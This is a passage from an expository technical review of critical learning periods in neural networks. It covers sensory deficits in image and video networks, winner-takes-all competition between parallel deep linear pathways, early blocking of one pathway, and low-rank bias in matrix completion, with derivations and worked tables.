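Accuracy fell much less than this shift would suggest, because half an image is often enough to recognise the object. The network had lost most of its use of the right half, but this lowers accuracy only on images where the right half contains something that the left doesn't. The experiment has both kinds of lock-in. The small drop in accuracy shows that the network computes a somewhat worse function, and the RSV shows that nearly everything it learned is stored in one branch.

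### Why the right half stays unused

In the deep linear networks of the previous section, dropping a sensor only delayed the learning of another. Kleinman and colleagues attribute the lasting effect in image networks to the more complicated loss surface of nonlinear networks, where training can settle on a worse solution.

A ResNet-18 can fit its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, and may be able to do so from the left halves alone, partly by memorising them. The right branch would then have almost no residual to learn from, even though the right halves would help the network classify new images.

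A control experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the training while randomly hiding each half of the image 10 percent of the time. When the left half is hidden, the network can reduce its error only by using the right half, so the right branch should still have something to learn from. But the units became one-sided as before, and after a long deficit the researchers could not read the class of an image from the network's representation of the right half alone. Similarly, the kitten walked into furniture when its good eye was covered. The network may have memorised the right halves of the training images too, or the learning rate may have been too low to rebuild the right branch.

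Kleinman and colleagues did not run a counterpart to closing both of a kitten's eyes. If they had also blurred both halves and then tested the right branch alone, they could have measured how much of its weakness came from the blur and how much from the sharp left half. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that the left half takes over, but not that its presence keeps the right branch from recovering.

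### Two sharp views that do not match

In the second type of deficit, which Kleinman and colleagues call *dissociation*, both halves of the input were sharp but came from different images. Half the time the network had to classify the left image, and the rest of the time the right one, with separate outputs for the two tasks. Each half was still useful by itself, but combining them had no benefit.

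After a long deficit of this kind and further training on matching halves, the units split into two groups, one with RSV values near −1 and the other with values near 1. This resembles the cortex of the monkeys with a squint. Accuracy fell less than after blur because the network could still use both halves, with a separate set of units for each.

During the deficit, the network learned separate features for the two halves. Once the halves matched, adding up these features already gave good answers, so there was little pressure to learn features that combine the two halves. Unlike blur, this deficit did not make one source dominant.

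The harm should be greater when a task depends on combining the sources. A single video frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether someone is opening or closing it, but two frames in order do. Kleinman and colleagues call information that exists only in the combination *synergistic*. To test this, they trained a transformer on Kinetics-400, a set of video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. The network received two frames from each clip, a multiple of a third of a second apart. For 20 of the 120 training epochs, the frames came from unrelated clips, and the label came from one of the two at random.

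When this deficit occurred in the sensitive early part of training, final test accuracy dropped by up to 20 percent, while later deficits did much less harm. The damage was larger than with the split photographs, as we would expect if the network had failed to learn how the frames relate and could not compensate by using each frame separately.

Developers often train one network on text and another on images, then join them. Kleinman and colleagues compare this to a long dissociation deficit and recommend training on all the sources together from the beginning. Their experiments make this a reasonable concern, but did not include networks that developers had trained separately on text and images.

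### Does the reconstruction remedy show that competition is the cause?

If the sources interfere because either can solve the task, a task that needs both should reduce the harm. Kleinman and colleagues tested this with the video transformer. They hid 75 percent of the patches in the two frames and trained the network, without labels, to fill them in. A visible patch in one frame can help to reconstruct a hidden patch in the other, so the network can still learn from relating the frames even if one frame would be enough to identify the action. They then *fine-tuned* the network, training it briefly on the actual task with labels and all patches visible.

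Training with a reconstruction stage removed most of the sensitivity to unrelated frames, which did little harm to final accuracy whether they came early or late in that stage. The competition account predicts this result, but the two training procedures also differed in several other ways.

The reconstruction stage lasted 800 epochs, of which 200 had unrelated frames. The deficit therefore took up a quarter of the stage, compared with a sixth of the training with labels. But after the earliest deficit, the network still had 600 epochs of matching frames in which to recover, while the network with labels had 100. The 20 epochs of fine-tuning also began with a new learning-rate schedule, and a higher rate alone can help a network recover.

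The deficit also affected the two tasks differently. When the network was trained on labels, unrelated frames made the target unpredictable, because the correct label could belong to either frame and nothing in the input indicated which. In reconstruction, every target stayed correct, and although the other frame became useless, the network could still learn to fill in each frame from its own visible patches.

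When Kleinman and colleagues measured RSV after reconstruction training without any deficit, the units fell into two groups, one more responsive to each frame. Fine-tuning made them only slightly more balanced. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion by Kleinman and colleagues that reconstruction might force units to encode information across the two frames. Reconstruction evidently protected accuracy without producing units that respond equally to both frames.

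Training without labels may also make networks more robust for reasons unrelated to competition. *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021) reports that networks trained on a sequence of tasks forget less of the earlier ones if they learn without labels, and suggests that they acquire more general features. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), features learned without labels became somewhat less useful for the first task when training moved to the second, but their usefulness then stayed nearly constant. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of such methods for image networks, confirms the advantage of training without labels, though forgetting still accumulates over long training.

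Resistance to forgetting can explain only part of the remedy. It would protect what a network had learned before a deficit began, but a network trained with the deficit from the start has nothing earlier to forget. In that case, resistance to forgetting might even preserve the deficit's effects. More general features are probably a better explanation, since they could remain useful once the frames match again.

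A further experiment could separate these explanations by training a network to reconstruct each frame from only its own visible patches, on the same schedule and with the same fine-tuning. The network would still have the long training and the task without labels, but it would not need to relate the two frames. If it recovered just as well, the benefit would not depend on training the network to relate the two sources.

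## 2022: parallel pathways compete to learn the same signal

Competition like that between a kitten's eyes needs at least two routes that can each carry the same signal, so a single deep linear chain doesn't reproduce it. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) analysed a network with such routes in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Its *pathways* are separate deep linear chains that receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Brains also have parallel pathways, which seem to make up most of the visual system in mice. Shi and colleagues asked whether pathways trained on the same loss would share features or divide them up.

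### Two pathways, one residual

Take two pathways. Multiplying the weight matrices along each one gives two matrices, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and the network's output for an input x is (Ω₁ + Ω₂)x. Let C be the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. If the inputs are whitened, gradient flow changes any weight matrix W in the first pathway according to

τ dW/dt = (layers after W)ᵀ (C − Ω₁ − Ω₂) (layers before W)ᵀ

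where ᵀ means swapping the rows and columns of a matrix. The two outer factors contain only weights from the first pathway. The middle factor is the residual, and it's the only place where the second pathway appears. Whatever one pathway learns therefore disappears from the gradients of both.

To turn this into equations for single modes, Shi and colleagues assumed very wide hidden layers with random starting weights. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so different modes hardly overlap inside a wide layer and we can follow each one separately. The approximation seems to work well, since in a simulation a pathway's matrix started as a random mixture of modes and separated into distinct modes within a few time steps.

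For a mode of strength s, each pathway then has one number per layer, and the product of these numbers is the pathway's *share* σ of the mode. The network has learned the mode when σ₁ + σ₂ = s. The loss is the same whether the shares are equal or one pathway has the whole mode, so the split depends entirely on the training dynamics.

Suppose that each pathway has L layers and that all the layers within a pathway have the same strength w for this mode, so that σ = w^L. They stay equal during training because they all receive the same gradient, which is the product of the other L − 1 layers and the residual:

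τ dw/dt = w^(L−1) (s − σ₁ − σ₂)

When all L layers change together, the share changes Lw^(L−1) times as fast as w. Multiplying the two and writing w in terms of σ gives one equation for each pathway:

τ dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) (s − σ₁ − σ₂)

With a single pathway, this is the S-shaped growth equation from the earlier theory. With two pathways, the growth of both shares depends on the same residual, so both stop growing when the residual reaches zero.

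### How depth turns a small lead into a large one

Dividing the last equation by σ gives the percentage growth rate of a share, which is proportional to σ^(1−2/L). With two layers, the exponent is zero, so both shares grow at the same percentage rate and their ratio stays constant. With three or more layers, the larger share has the higher percentage growth rate, so its lead keeps widening.

We can calculate the final split without following training through time. Dividing the equation for one pathway by the equation for the other removes the residual, and integrating the result shows that, for L greater than 2,

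σ₁^(−(1−2/L)) − σ₂^(−(1−2/L))

stays constant throughout training. Shi and colleagues reached the same relation as an approximation for strong modes. (Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, print an exponent of L − 1 for the ratio of the two growth rates. That is correct for the strengths w of single layers, but for shares the exponent is 2 − 2/L.)

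The three-layer case is the easiest to picture because the conserved quantity is the difference between 1/w in the two pathways. Each 1/w falls at a speed equal to the residual, which is the same for both, so the gap between them stays constant. For a mode of strength 10 and starting shares of 0.02 and 0.01, the values of 1/w are 3.68 and 4.64, a gap of 0.96. When the first share has grown to 1, its 1/w is also 1, while the second pathway's is 1.96, which corresponds to a share of only 0.13. By the end of training, the values of 1/w are 0.47 and 1.43, and the shares are 9.66 and 0.34, so the ratio between the shares has grown from 2 to about 28.

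The same starting shares lead to very different splits at different depths:

| Layers per pathway | What stays constant | Final share of pathway 1 | Final share of pathway 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ₁ − σ₂ | 5.005 | 4.995 |
| 2 | σ₁ / σ₂ | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | σ₂^(−1/3) − σ₁^(−1/3) | 9.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | σ₂^(−1/2) − σ₁^(−1/2) | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| Very many | 1/σ₂ − 1/σ₁ | 9.98 | 0.02 |

In the very deep limit, the second pathway only doubles its starting share while the first grows about 500-fold. Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. If both starting shares are a hundred times smaller, the pathways still end at 6.67 and 3.33 with two layers, but with three layers the second pathway ends at about 0.008.

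The data don't favour the first pathway here. It is stronger only because its weights had a head start, which may be due to chance or to a temporary deficit in the other pathway. Without the first pathway, the second would learn the whole mode. Removing one pathway therefore helps the other, as it did when Guillery silenced part of a kitten's open eye.

The network computes the right function but stays at this split, because any split with the right total leaves no residual to move the weights. The second pathway can still learn, however. If we deleted the first pathway after training, the residual would return and the second would start growing again, much as a weak eye can improve in adults who lose the use of the good one.

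### Why infinitely wide networks share features equally

The table applies only when all layers of a pathway start out equally small. Shi and colleagues analysed a different initialization, in which the pathways' depth matters much less at first.

With their random weights, the earlier layers of a pathway all start with a strength of about 1 for each mode, in suitably chosen units. The last layer starts near zero, because its random weights have almost no overlap with the mode's output pattern. If p is the strength of the last layer, the strength of each earlier layer is √(1 + p²) throughout training, and

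τ dp/dt = (1 + p²)^((L−1)/2) (s − σ₁ − σ₂)

While p is small, the first factor is close to 1 in both pathways, however deep they are. The shares therefore grow by equal amounts, as in a one-layer network, rather than by equal percentages or faster. The lead starts to widen only once p is no longer small compared with 1.

This makes the split much more even. With starting shares of 0.02 and 0.01 again, and a mode of strength 10, two three-layer pathways end at 5.13 and 4.87, instead of 9.66 and 0.34. Even with eight layers, the split is only about 5.7 to 4.3. The outcome therefore depends on both the starting shares and whether the other layers were already strong enough to carry the signal when training began.

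In an infinitely wide network, p starts at exactly zero in every pathway, so the pathways remain identical and end up sharing each mode equally. Real networks have finite width, and chance gives one pathway a small lead. Shi and colleagues plotted training from 100 random starts for a mode of strength 10, with pathways of 2, 3, 8 and 13 layers. The curves bent further from an equal split, towards one pathway or the other, when the pathways were deeper and when the starting values varied more (a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01).

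The infinite-width result and the winner-takes-all result are both correct, but they apply to different starting conditions. Shi and colleagues expect practical networks to be closer to winner-takes-all than their formula suggests, because engineers don't necessarily scale the starting weights with network width as the theory assumes. Without that scaling, the chance differences between pathways are larger.

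### Simulations with and without nonlinear steps

Shi and colleagues then trained networks with two pathways and 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The task had eight items with 15 properties each, arranged in a category tree like the one with the canary and the salmon. With two layers per pathway, the pathways are just arbitrary halves of one hidden layer, and the modes divided about evenly between them. With three or four layers the split was uneven, and with seven, the strongest modes were concentrated in one pathway or the other.

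The winner-takes-all competition happens separately for each mode, so one pathway can learn the first mode and the other the second. A new random initialization changed which pathway learned which mode.

The general trend was the same with nonlinear steps added, either ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or tanh, which squeezes large values into a limited range. The effect can therefore occur in nonlinear networks, but individual runs on a task with only eight examples can't show how common it is. Shi and colleagues also mention AlexNet, an image network from 2012 whose developers split it into two pathways to run on two graphics processors. One pathway learned mostly colour and the other mostly texture. This fits the theory, though AlexNet wasn't designed to test it.

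### Shallower pathways have a head start

If the pathways differ in depth, the winner depends on depth rather than chance. In a pathway with L layers, a share σ below 1 grows at a rate proportional to Lσ^(2−2/L), so small shares grow faster in shallower pathways. If a three-layer pathway and a seven-layer pathway both start with a share of 0.01, the shallower one initially grows about two and a half times as fast. For a mode of strength 10, the shallower pathway ends with a share of 9.92 and the deeper one with 0.08.

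Kim and Lee trained pairs of linear pathways with three, five or seven layers from equal starting shares. The shallower pathway learned more of the signal early in training, as the equation predicts, but a large enough learning rate later moved part of the signal to the deeper one.

The shallower pathway has this advantage only because it leaves the flat part of its S-shaped curve sooner; both pathways can represent the mode perfectly. A designer who gives sound fewer layers than images may therefore favour sound unintentionally, even if both inputs predict the target equally well.

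### The neural race

A pathway can also learn faster by serving several purposes at once. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied this in *The Neural Race Reduction*, using *gated deep linear networks*, in which the layers form a branching graph and gates switch connections on or off for each example. The researchers choose the gates in advance, as part of the dataset. Each route through the network is linear, but different examples take different routes, so the network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions.

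In a network with parallel pathways, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all the pathways that pass through it. The new element in the theory is that a matrix shared by many pathways therefore receives a larger gradient and learns faster, other things being equal.

The paper's main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output. The inputs might be pictures rotated by M different angles, and the outputs M different ways of numbering the classes. The network has to handle all M² combinations, each of which is a route from input to output. Each kind of input has its own first layer, and each kind of output has its own last layer. Between these layers, the network can use a separate hidden matrix for each route or pass several routes through a shared one. Both arrangements can solve the task without error.

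If P routes share a hidden matrix, the equations for that matrix contain a factor of P, and those for the first and last layers contain a factor of √P. Ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output make 100 routes. If all of them share one hidden matrix, it learns 100 times as fast as a separate matrix with the same weights, and the outer layers learn 10 times as fast. When a network has both shared and separate pathways, they compete to reduce the same errors. The most widely shared pathway finishes first and leaves little for the others to learn.

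In this case early dominance is useful. A network with a shared representation can handle combinations it has never seen, because its first layers convert every kind of input into the same internal code, which all of its last layers can use. In simulations, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen found that this worked reliably once training covered about 40 percent of the routes. With fewer, the shared pathway didn't learn fast enough to dominate. They found a similar threshold with transformed versions of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, in networks with up to 10,000 routes.

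This competition also depends on small starting weights. With large ones, the networks still learned the routes they were trained on, but each kind of input kept its own random representation and the untrained routes failed. The large weights already provided enough random features to solve the training task, so the networks didn't need to develop a shared representation. Small starting weights can therefore let a chance lead between equivalent pathways grow, and can also let a more reusable pathway win against less reusable ones.

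### How ReLU networks choose a route

In an ordinary nonlinear network, the gates depend on the weights instead of being set by hand. A ReLU unit is off whenever its input is negative, so the pattern of active units can change as the weights change during training. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) examines which pattern develops when a task has several solutions.

Their simplest task has four examples with three input numbers each. The first two numbers form an "exclusive or" problem, which no linear rule can solve. The third number is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear rule can use it to solve the task whenever Δ is above zero, but a small Δ makes it a weak source.

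Jarvis and colleagues worked out exact learning curves for two gated networks. One used the linear solution and had two pathways. The other solved the exclusive-or problem with four pathways, one for each example. They then trained a ReLU network with 128 hidden units. For every Δ they tried, its loss closely followed the curve of whichever gated network learned faster. The two gated networks learn equally fast when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below this value, the ReLU network used the nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available.

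The network therefore settled on the solution it learned faster, which wasn't always the simpler one. Several pathways could also end up sharing a task. In a larger task, the network had to output different properties of the same objects in each of three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues could reproduce its behaviour with one general pathway and three others, each active in two of the contexts. Each of these three also produced wrong answers for some properties, which the other pathways learned to cancel. Reusing units across contexts sped up learning, and networks reused them more as the number of contexts and hidden layers grew.

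### Frequencies inside a single neuron

A similar race can take place within one hidden unit. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small nonlinear networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number n. With n = 23, this is addition on a 23-hour clock, so 20 + 5 gives 2. Networks tend to solve this task with waves that repeat as the numbers go round the clock.

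A hidden neuron has one weight for each of the 23 possible inputs, and any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves with 11 different frequencies. At the start of training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. After training, He and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons in their ReLU network had weights that followed a single frequency.

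To explain this, they analysed neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. A third quantity, D, measures how far the two waves are from their ideal alignment, in which the phase of the output wave is twice that of the input wave. While all the weights are small,

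dα/dt ≈ 2n αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ n α² cos D

A frequency grows fastest when its misalignment, D, is near zero. At 60 degrees it grows half as fast, and beyond 90 degrees it shrinks at first. Training also reduces the misalignment, and does so faster for larger waves, so a frequency that starts well aligned grows faster and its alignment then improves faster too. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial misalignment will, with high probability, come to dominate the neuron.

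The equations closely resemble those for a linear pathway with three layers. Because the neuron squares its input, a frequency's contribution is proportional to α²β, a product of three factors. For an aligned frequency, α soon settles at about √2 times β, so the second equation becomes dβ/dt ≈ 2nβ² and 1/β falls at a constant rate, as 1/w did in the three-layer pathway before the residual shrank. If two aligned frequencies start with β at 0.02 and 0.01, by the time the first reaches 0.2, the second is only at about 0.018, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

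But the frequencies share no residual at this stage. The equations for one frequency don't depend on the others, so removing the winner would not make the runner-up grow faster. He and colleagues describe this as competition, but it's more like a race in separate lanes. Parallel pathways also grow almost independently early on, because both face nearly the full residual. They begin to slow each other only when the leader has learned enough to reduce it. A lead that grows during training is therefore not sufficient evidence that one feature is suppressing another. Showing suppression requires removing the stronger feature and checking whether the weaker one does better.

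The exact analysis applies to squaring neurons, but it also describes ReLU neurons fairly well. When He and colleagues started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency, that frequency stayed dominant, with small amounts leaking into its multiples. They showed that this leakage decreases with the square of the multiple.

A frequency that loses within one neuron can still be learned by another, because neurons start with different random weights and settle on different frequencies. All 11 frequencies were present among the 512 neurons. With squaring neurons, however, training often became unstable. A few neurons that happened to start well aligned grew so quickly that they dominated the output, and the rest didn't grow enough.

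The losing frequencies can also persist within a neuron for thousands of steps. In another experiment, the network trained with strong weight decay on 75 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. By about step 2,200, it had memorised these pairs and each neuron had a leading frequency, but traces of the other frequencies remained, and the network still failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. Test accuracy approached 100 percent only around step 10,000, after weight decay had removed most of these traces.

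## 2023: blocking one pathway early decides where features are learned

When two equal pathways compete for a mode, small differences in their starting weights decide which one learns it. In the first half of their 2023 paper on deep linear networks, Kleinman and colleagues used a deficit to influence the outcome instead of relying on chance. They took Shi and colleagues' two-pathway network, called the pathways A and B, and briefly stopped B from learning.

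### How the block works

During the block, B's weights stay frozen, but the network still adds B's output to A's. A therefore trains on the usual residual, and only A's contribution to the sum changes. When the block ends, B resumes training from the weights it had before, with the same learning rate and training rule.

Kleinman and colleagues also describe this as cutting off B's input, like suturing an eye. Without input, B would output nothing, so in this description they correct the target by subtracting what B would have contributed, which leaves A to learn only the unexplained part. The correction hardly matters early in training, because B's output is close to zero, but it matters much more once B has learned something.

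### A delay of a few epochs

They first solved the equations for a single mode of strength 10, without training a full network. They plotted B's share against A's, so each run is a curve from near zero to the line where the two shares add up to 10. The plots cover 100 random starts and pathways of 2 to 13 layers. Blocking B for the first 15 epochs moved the end points towards A, and the shift was larger in deeper networks. The same block from epoch 100 to 115 had a negligible effect, and on average neither pathway dominated.

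The growth law from the previous section explains the role of depth. A share σ in a pathway with L layers grows in proportion to σ^(2−2/L) times the residual. Suppose both pathways start with a share of 0.01, and B stays frozen until A reaches 0.32. With two layers, the ratio between the shares stays constant once both can grow, so A keeps its 32-to-1 lead and the final shares are about 9.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

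With four layers, the difference in 1/√σ between the two pathways is constant. At the end of the block, 1/√σ is 1.77 for A and 10 for B, a gap of 8.23. By the end of training, A has almost the whole mode and its 1/√σ has fallen to 0.32. B's must then be 8.55, which corresponds to a share of 0.014, so B has hardly grown since the start.

Training stops there, because the residual is zero and neither pathway has a gradient left. (Kim and Lee showed that this holds only for small learning rates.)

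This example gives A the same lead at both depths, whereas Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the same number of epochs at every depth. Deep pathways start slowly, so a block of fixed length gives A a smaller lead in a deeper network. Even so, the effect grew with depth. In a second set of simulations, every layer of both pathways started at 0.005 and B was blocked for only the first five epochs, when both shares were barely changing. A still learned more of the mode than B, and its advantage was larger with four layers than with two.

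With the step size of 0.01 that they used, five epochs amount to 0.05τ. For these settings, the growth law gives the following results:

| Layers per pathway | A's lead over B when the block ends | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 percent | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 percent | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.005 percent | 9.4 | 0.6 |

A tiny lead is enough because the block acts as a delay. B follows the same growth curve as A, 0.05τ behind, until the residual begins to shrink. In a deeper pathway, the curve rises more steeply after the flat part, so A can learn more of the mode before B catches up. A five-epoch block sets B back by the same amount whether it occurs at the start of the flat part or just before the rise.

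These numbers assume that the pathways start out exactly equal. If two four-layer pathways with such small weights differed at random by even 1 percent, that difference would far outweigh a lead of 0.005 percent, and the winner would again be random. The first set of simulations did have random starts, but their earlier layers began at a strength of about 1, and the block changed the shares by more than the random differences did.

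One pathway can also take over without a block or great depth. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear network with two hidden units, equivalent to two pathways of two layers each. In their analysis, one pathway learns the whole task alone if it practically finishes learning before the other begins. As the first pathway learns, it also further delays the second's start by leaving it less residual error to learn from.

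In their network, the advantage comes from unequal layers. A pathway's imbalance, λ, is its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights, and it stays constant during training. For whitened inputs and a mode of strength s, the pathway's speed depends on √(4s² + λ²). With s = 1, raising λ from 0 to 3 increases this from 2 to about 3.6. Jarvis and colleagues found a clear transition from shared to one-sided learning as the faster pathway's imbalance grew, and giving the slower pathway a similar imbalance counteracted this shift.

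### Early, middle and late blocks

Kleinman and colleagues then trained a full network with four layers per pathway and 100 units in each layer. The task was again the tree of eight items and 15 properties. All eight items share one property, each half shares another, each pair shares a third, and each item has one property of its own. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge* (2023), the first version of their paper, prints the full tree.

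The strengths of the modes follow from this structure. The growth law also gives an estimate of when a network without a block would have learned half of each mode, if we take one epoch as 0.01τ to match the learning rate of 0.01:

| What the mode represents | Number of modes | Strength | Half learned at about epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all the items have in common | 1 | √15 ≈ 3.87 | 120 |
| The difference between the two halves | 1 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 180 |
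| The difference between the pairs in a half | 2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 270 |
| The difference between the items in a pair | 4 | 1 | 450 |

The researchers gave both pathways nearly identical starting weights, aligned with the modes, so that each had a share of about 0.01 in every mode. Without a block, A and B would have split each mode about equally. Ordinary random weights usually give an uneven split at this depth, which would have made the effect of the block harder to see.

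The 2023 experiments blocked pathway B for 150 epochs, starting at epoch 0, 400 or 750. When the block started at epoch 0, pathway A eventually learned all the modes, though it hadn't finished when the block ended at epoch 150. By the growth law, A's share of the weakest modes was only about 0.020 at that point, compared with 0.010 for B, but this twofold lead is enough to give A about 94 percent of them in the end.

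By epoch 400, the network had learned the four strongest modes, with equal shares in both pathways, and the middle block left these unchanged. It affected only the four weakest modes, which were still mostly unlearned. The growth law predicts that pathway A ends up with roughly 85 percent of each of these weaker modes. The block at epoch 750 had a negligible effect because there was nothing left to learn.

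Each mode thus has its own critical period, which closes when the network has learned that mode and no residual is left to drive further learning. The learning rate was constant, and the weights could change as easily at epoch 750 as at epoch 0.

The model explains the end of a critical period better than its beginning. In the model, B is fully susceptible from the first epoch, but kittens and image networks were most susceptible some time after the start.

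Kleinman and colleagues repeated the three blocks in networks with three layers per pathway and a tanh or ReLU nonlinearity. The tanh network showed the same pattern. In the ReLU network, the middle block also slightly shifted the four strongest modes, which the network had only partly learned by then. This made the boundary between affected and unaffected features less sharp, but every mode still ended up in A after the early block, and the late block still had almost no effect. The effect therefore also occurs in nonlinear networks, at least on this small task.

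### Guillery's lesion in a linear network

Kleinman and colleagues simulated Guillery's experiment with two three-layer pathways, B for the sutured eye and A for the open one. They blocked B for the first 200 epochs. To represent the lesion in the open eye, they held A's share of the second mode at zero throughout training. This mode is the difference between the two halves of the items. B learned it after the block ended, and A learned the other modes. Guillery's lesion likewise protected the closed eye's cells only in the patch corresponding to the lesion.

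This result follows from the growth law because the modes don't interact in this network. In the second mode, B has no competitor, so the full residual remains when the block ends. In every other mode, B is 200 epochs behind. The simulation shows that competition for a residual is sufficient to produce Guillery's pattern, although the cats' brains may have produced it in another way. The lesions also differ, since Guillery removed one location in the visual field, while the simulation removed a pattern that involves all eight items.

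We can also infer from the model that freezing both pathways, the equivalent of closing both eyes, postpones all learning. Once unfrozen, the pathways divide the modes as they would have without the block. This fits the milder effect of closing both of a kitten's eyes, but not the harm that remained, because the model doesn't include damage from disuse.

### What stays locked in

Kleinman and colleagues point out that their network ended with the same overall function no matter when the block occurred. Both pathways receive the same input, so A can supply anything that B does not. The block determines where the network stores a feature but does not affect final performance. We would notice the difference only by removing A.

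In their image networks, by contrast, an early deficit also reduced accuracy somewhat, because the two branches received different halves of the picture. This loss can't occur when both pathways receive identical inputs. Identical inputs also make it impossible to study what happens when one source predicts the target better than the other, since any difference between the pathways must come from their weights.

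A late block is harmless partly because we keep counting B's output. Suppose two four-layer pathways have each learned half of a mode, and we then silence B. Half of the target is unexplained again, so A grows until it carries the whole mode. When B returns, it still carries its old half, so the total is one and a half times the target and both shares shrink. Under the growth law, the final split is about 64 to 36 in A's favor. This imbalance is milder than the one an early block causes, but it lasts. Silencing is arguably the closer comparison to suturing a real eye, since a sutured eye stops sending useful signals.

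Recovery also differs. If we silence A, B can still learn the mode at any point in training, about as quickly as an untrained pathway would. Kittens forced to use the deprived eye did not recover like this, and monkeys recovered fully only when very young. Competition for a residual can explain why reopening an eye is not enough, but something else, such as declining plasticity, must explain why forced use failed.

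*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) studies networks that gradually become harder to train, and treats this as a separate problem from the critical periods in deep linear networks. It attributes those critical periods to winner-takes-all dynamics, in which one half of the network compensates for an artificial defect in the other.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on the network's depth and the structure of the data. The first version of the paper said they depend *only* on these two factors, and the later version dropped "only". The change is justified because the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and the balance between layers all affect the split between pathways, even when the depth and the data stay the same.

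### A related model in which performance suffers

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, used a different solvable model from statistical physics. A fixed "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. Both networks have one hidden layer with an S-shaped activation function. When the number of inputs is very large, exact equations describe how the student's average error on new examples changes during training. The results are preliminary.

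In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues started students on a slightly wrong teacher, whose weights were the true teacher's weights multiplied by a number γ, plus random noise of relative size √(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.95, the noise is about 0.31 times as large as the original weights. The students trained for a million steps on the wrong teacher and then for four million on the true one. For all three values of γ, from 0.85 to 0.95, they levelled off at a higher error than a student trained only on the true teacher for four million steps, even though they already had a good approximation of the task when they switched.

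Lee and colleagues trace this to the hidden units, which in a successful student usually come to match individual units of the teacher. If the first phase ends before this matching is complete, later learning can slow down considerably. The student might still catch up with more training, so the experiment shows a long delay but not permanent damage. This experiment also has no competing pathways, because the misleading labels and then the correct ones reach the student through the same inputs and weights.

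The second experiment is closer to the blocked pathway. Lee and colleagues froze the weights into some of the student's hidden units for part of training. If the freeze lasted longer than a certain time, these units never became active after their release, and the student had only the units that had been free from the start. We would expect this if the free units had already removed the residual that the others needed in order to learn.

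Random errors in the labels, called *label noise*, change the outcome because a student can never fit them completely, so some residual always remains. Above a certain level of noise, the frozen units eventually became active. With less noise they stayed inactive, which could make the student less accurate because a network with more active units can average out more of the noise. Where a feature is stored can therefore also affect performance, even though every hidden unit receives the same input.

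## 2023: training first on one task can spoil generalization on the next

Blocking a pathway changed where the network stored its features but not what it finally computed. In the second half of the same paper, Kleinman and colleagues studied a case where early training can also make the final answers wrong. They trained a single chain of layers, with no competing pathway, on one task and then switched to another. The network retained modes from the first task that a network trained only on the second would never have learned.

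### Filling in a table

*Matrix completion* means filling in a table when only some of its entries are known. A film service, for example, might have a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, but know only the ratings customers have given. Any numbers in the empty cells would be consistent with the known ratings, so filling them in requires an assumption about the table.

The usual assumption is that the matrix has low *rank*, which is the number of modes with a singular value above zero. If customers differ only in how much they like comedy and how much they like suspense, two modes describe all their ratings. In a two-by-two table of rank 1, the products along the two diagonals are equal, so if the top row is 1 and 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6.

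Low rank helps because it leaves fewer numbers to determine. We can write an n-by-n matrix of rank r as an n-by-r matrix times an r-by-n matrix. The two factors together contain 2nr numbers, of which r² are redundant, leaving r(2n − r) free parameters. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but only 975 free parameters if its rank is 5 and 1,900 if its rank is 10.

### Why deep networks find low-rank answers

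A one-layer network can't fill in a matrix's missing entries. Its weights are the entries themselves, so an entry without data has no gradient and keeps its random starting value. With two or more layers, the matrix is a product of weight matrices, and changing one weight affects many entries.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. Gradient descent on the matrix itself fitted the measurements but did not recover the matrix. Gradient descent on a product of two factors came close to the true matrix if the starting weights and the steps were small, even though the factors were large enough to produce a matrix of any rank. The solutions had a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured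 that training finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the data, and proved this for a special class of measurements.

The bias toward low rank is stronger in products of more than two matrices. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When they revealed few entries, networks with three or four layers recovered the rest much more accurately than networks with two. In these cases the networks reached a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm, which is evidence against the 2017 conjecture. Arora and colleagues suspect that no single norm describes this bias, and explain it by how the singular values grow.

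In a network with L layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate of Lσ^(2−2/L) times the pull of the data on its mode. This is the growth law for parallel pathways again. Suppose two modes start at 0.01, and the observed entries always pull the second 80 percent as hard as the first. When the first reaches 10, the second has reached:

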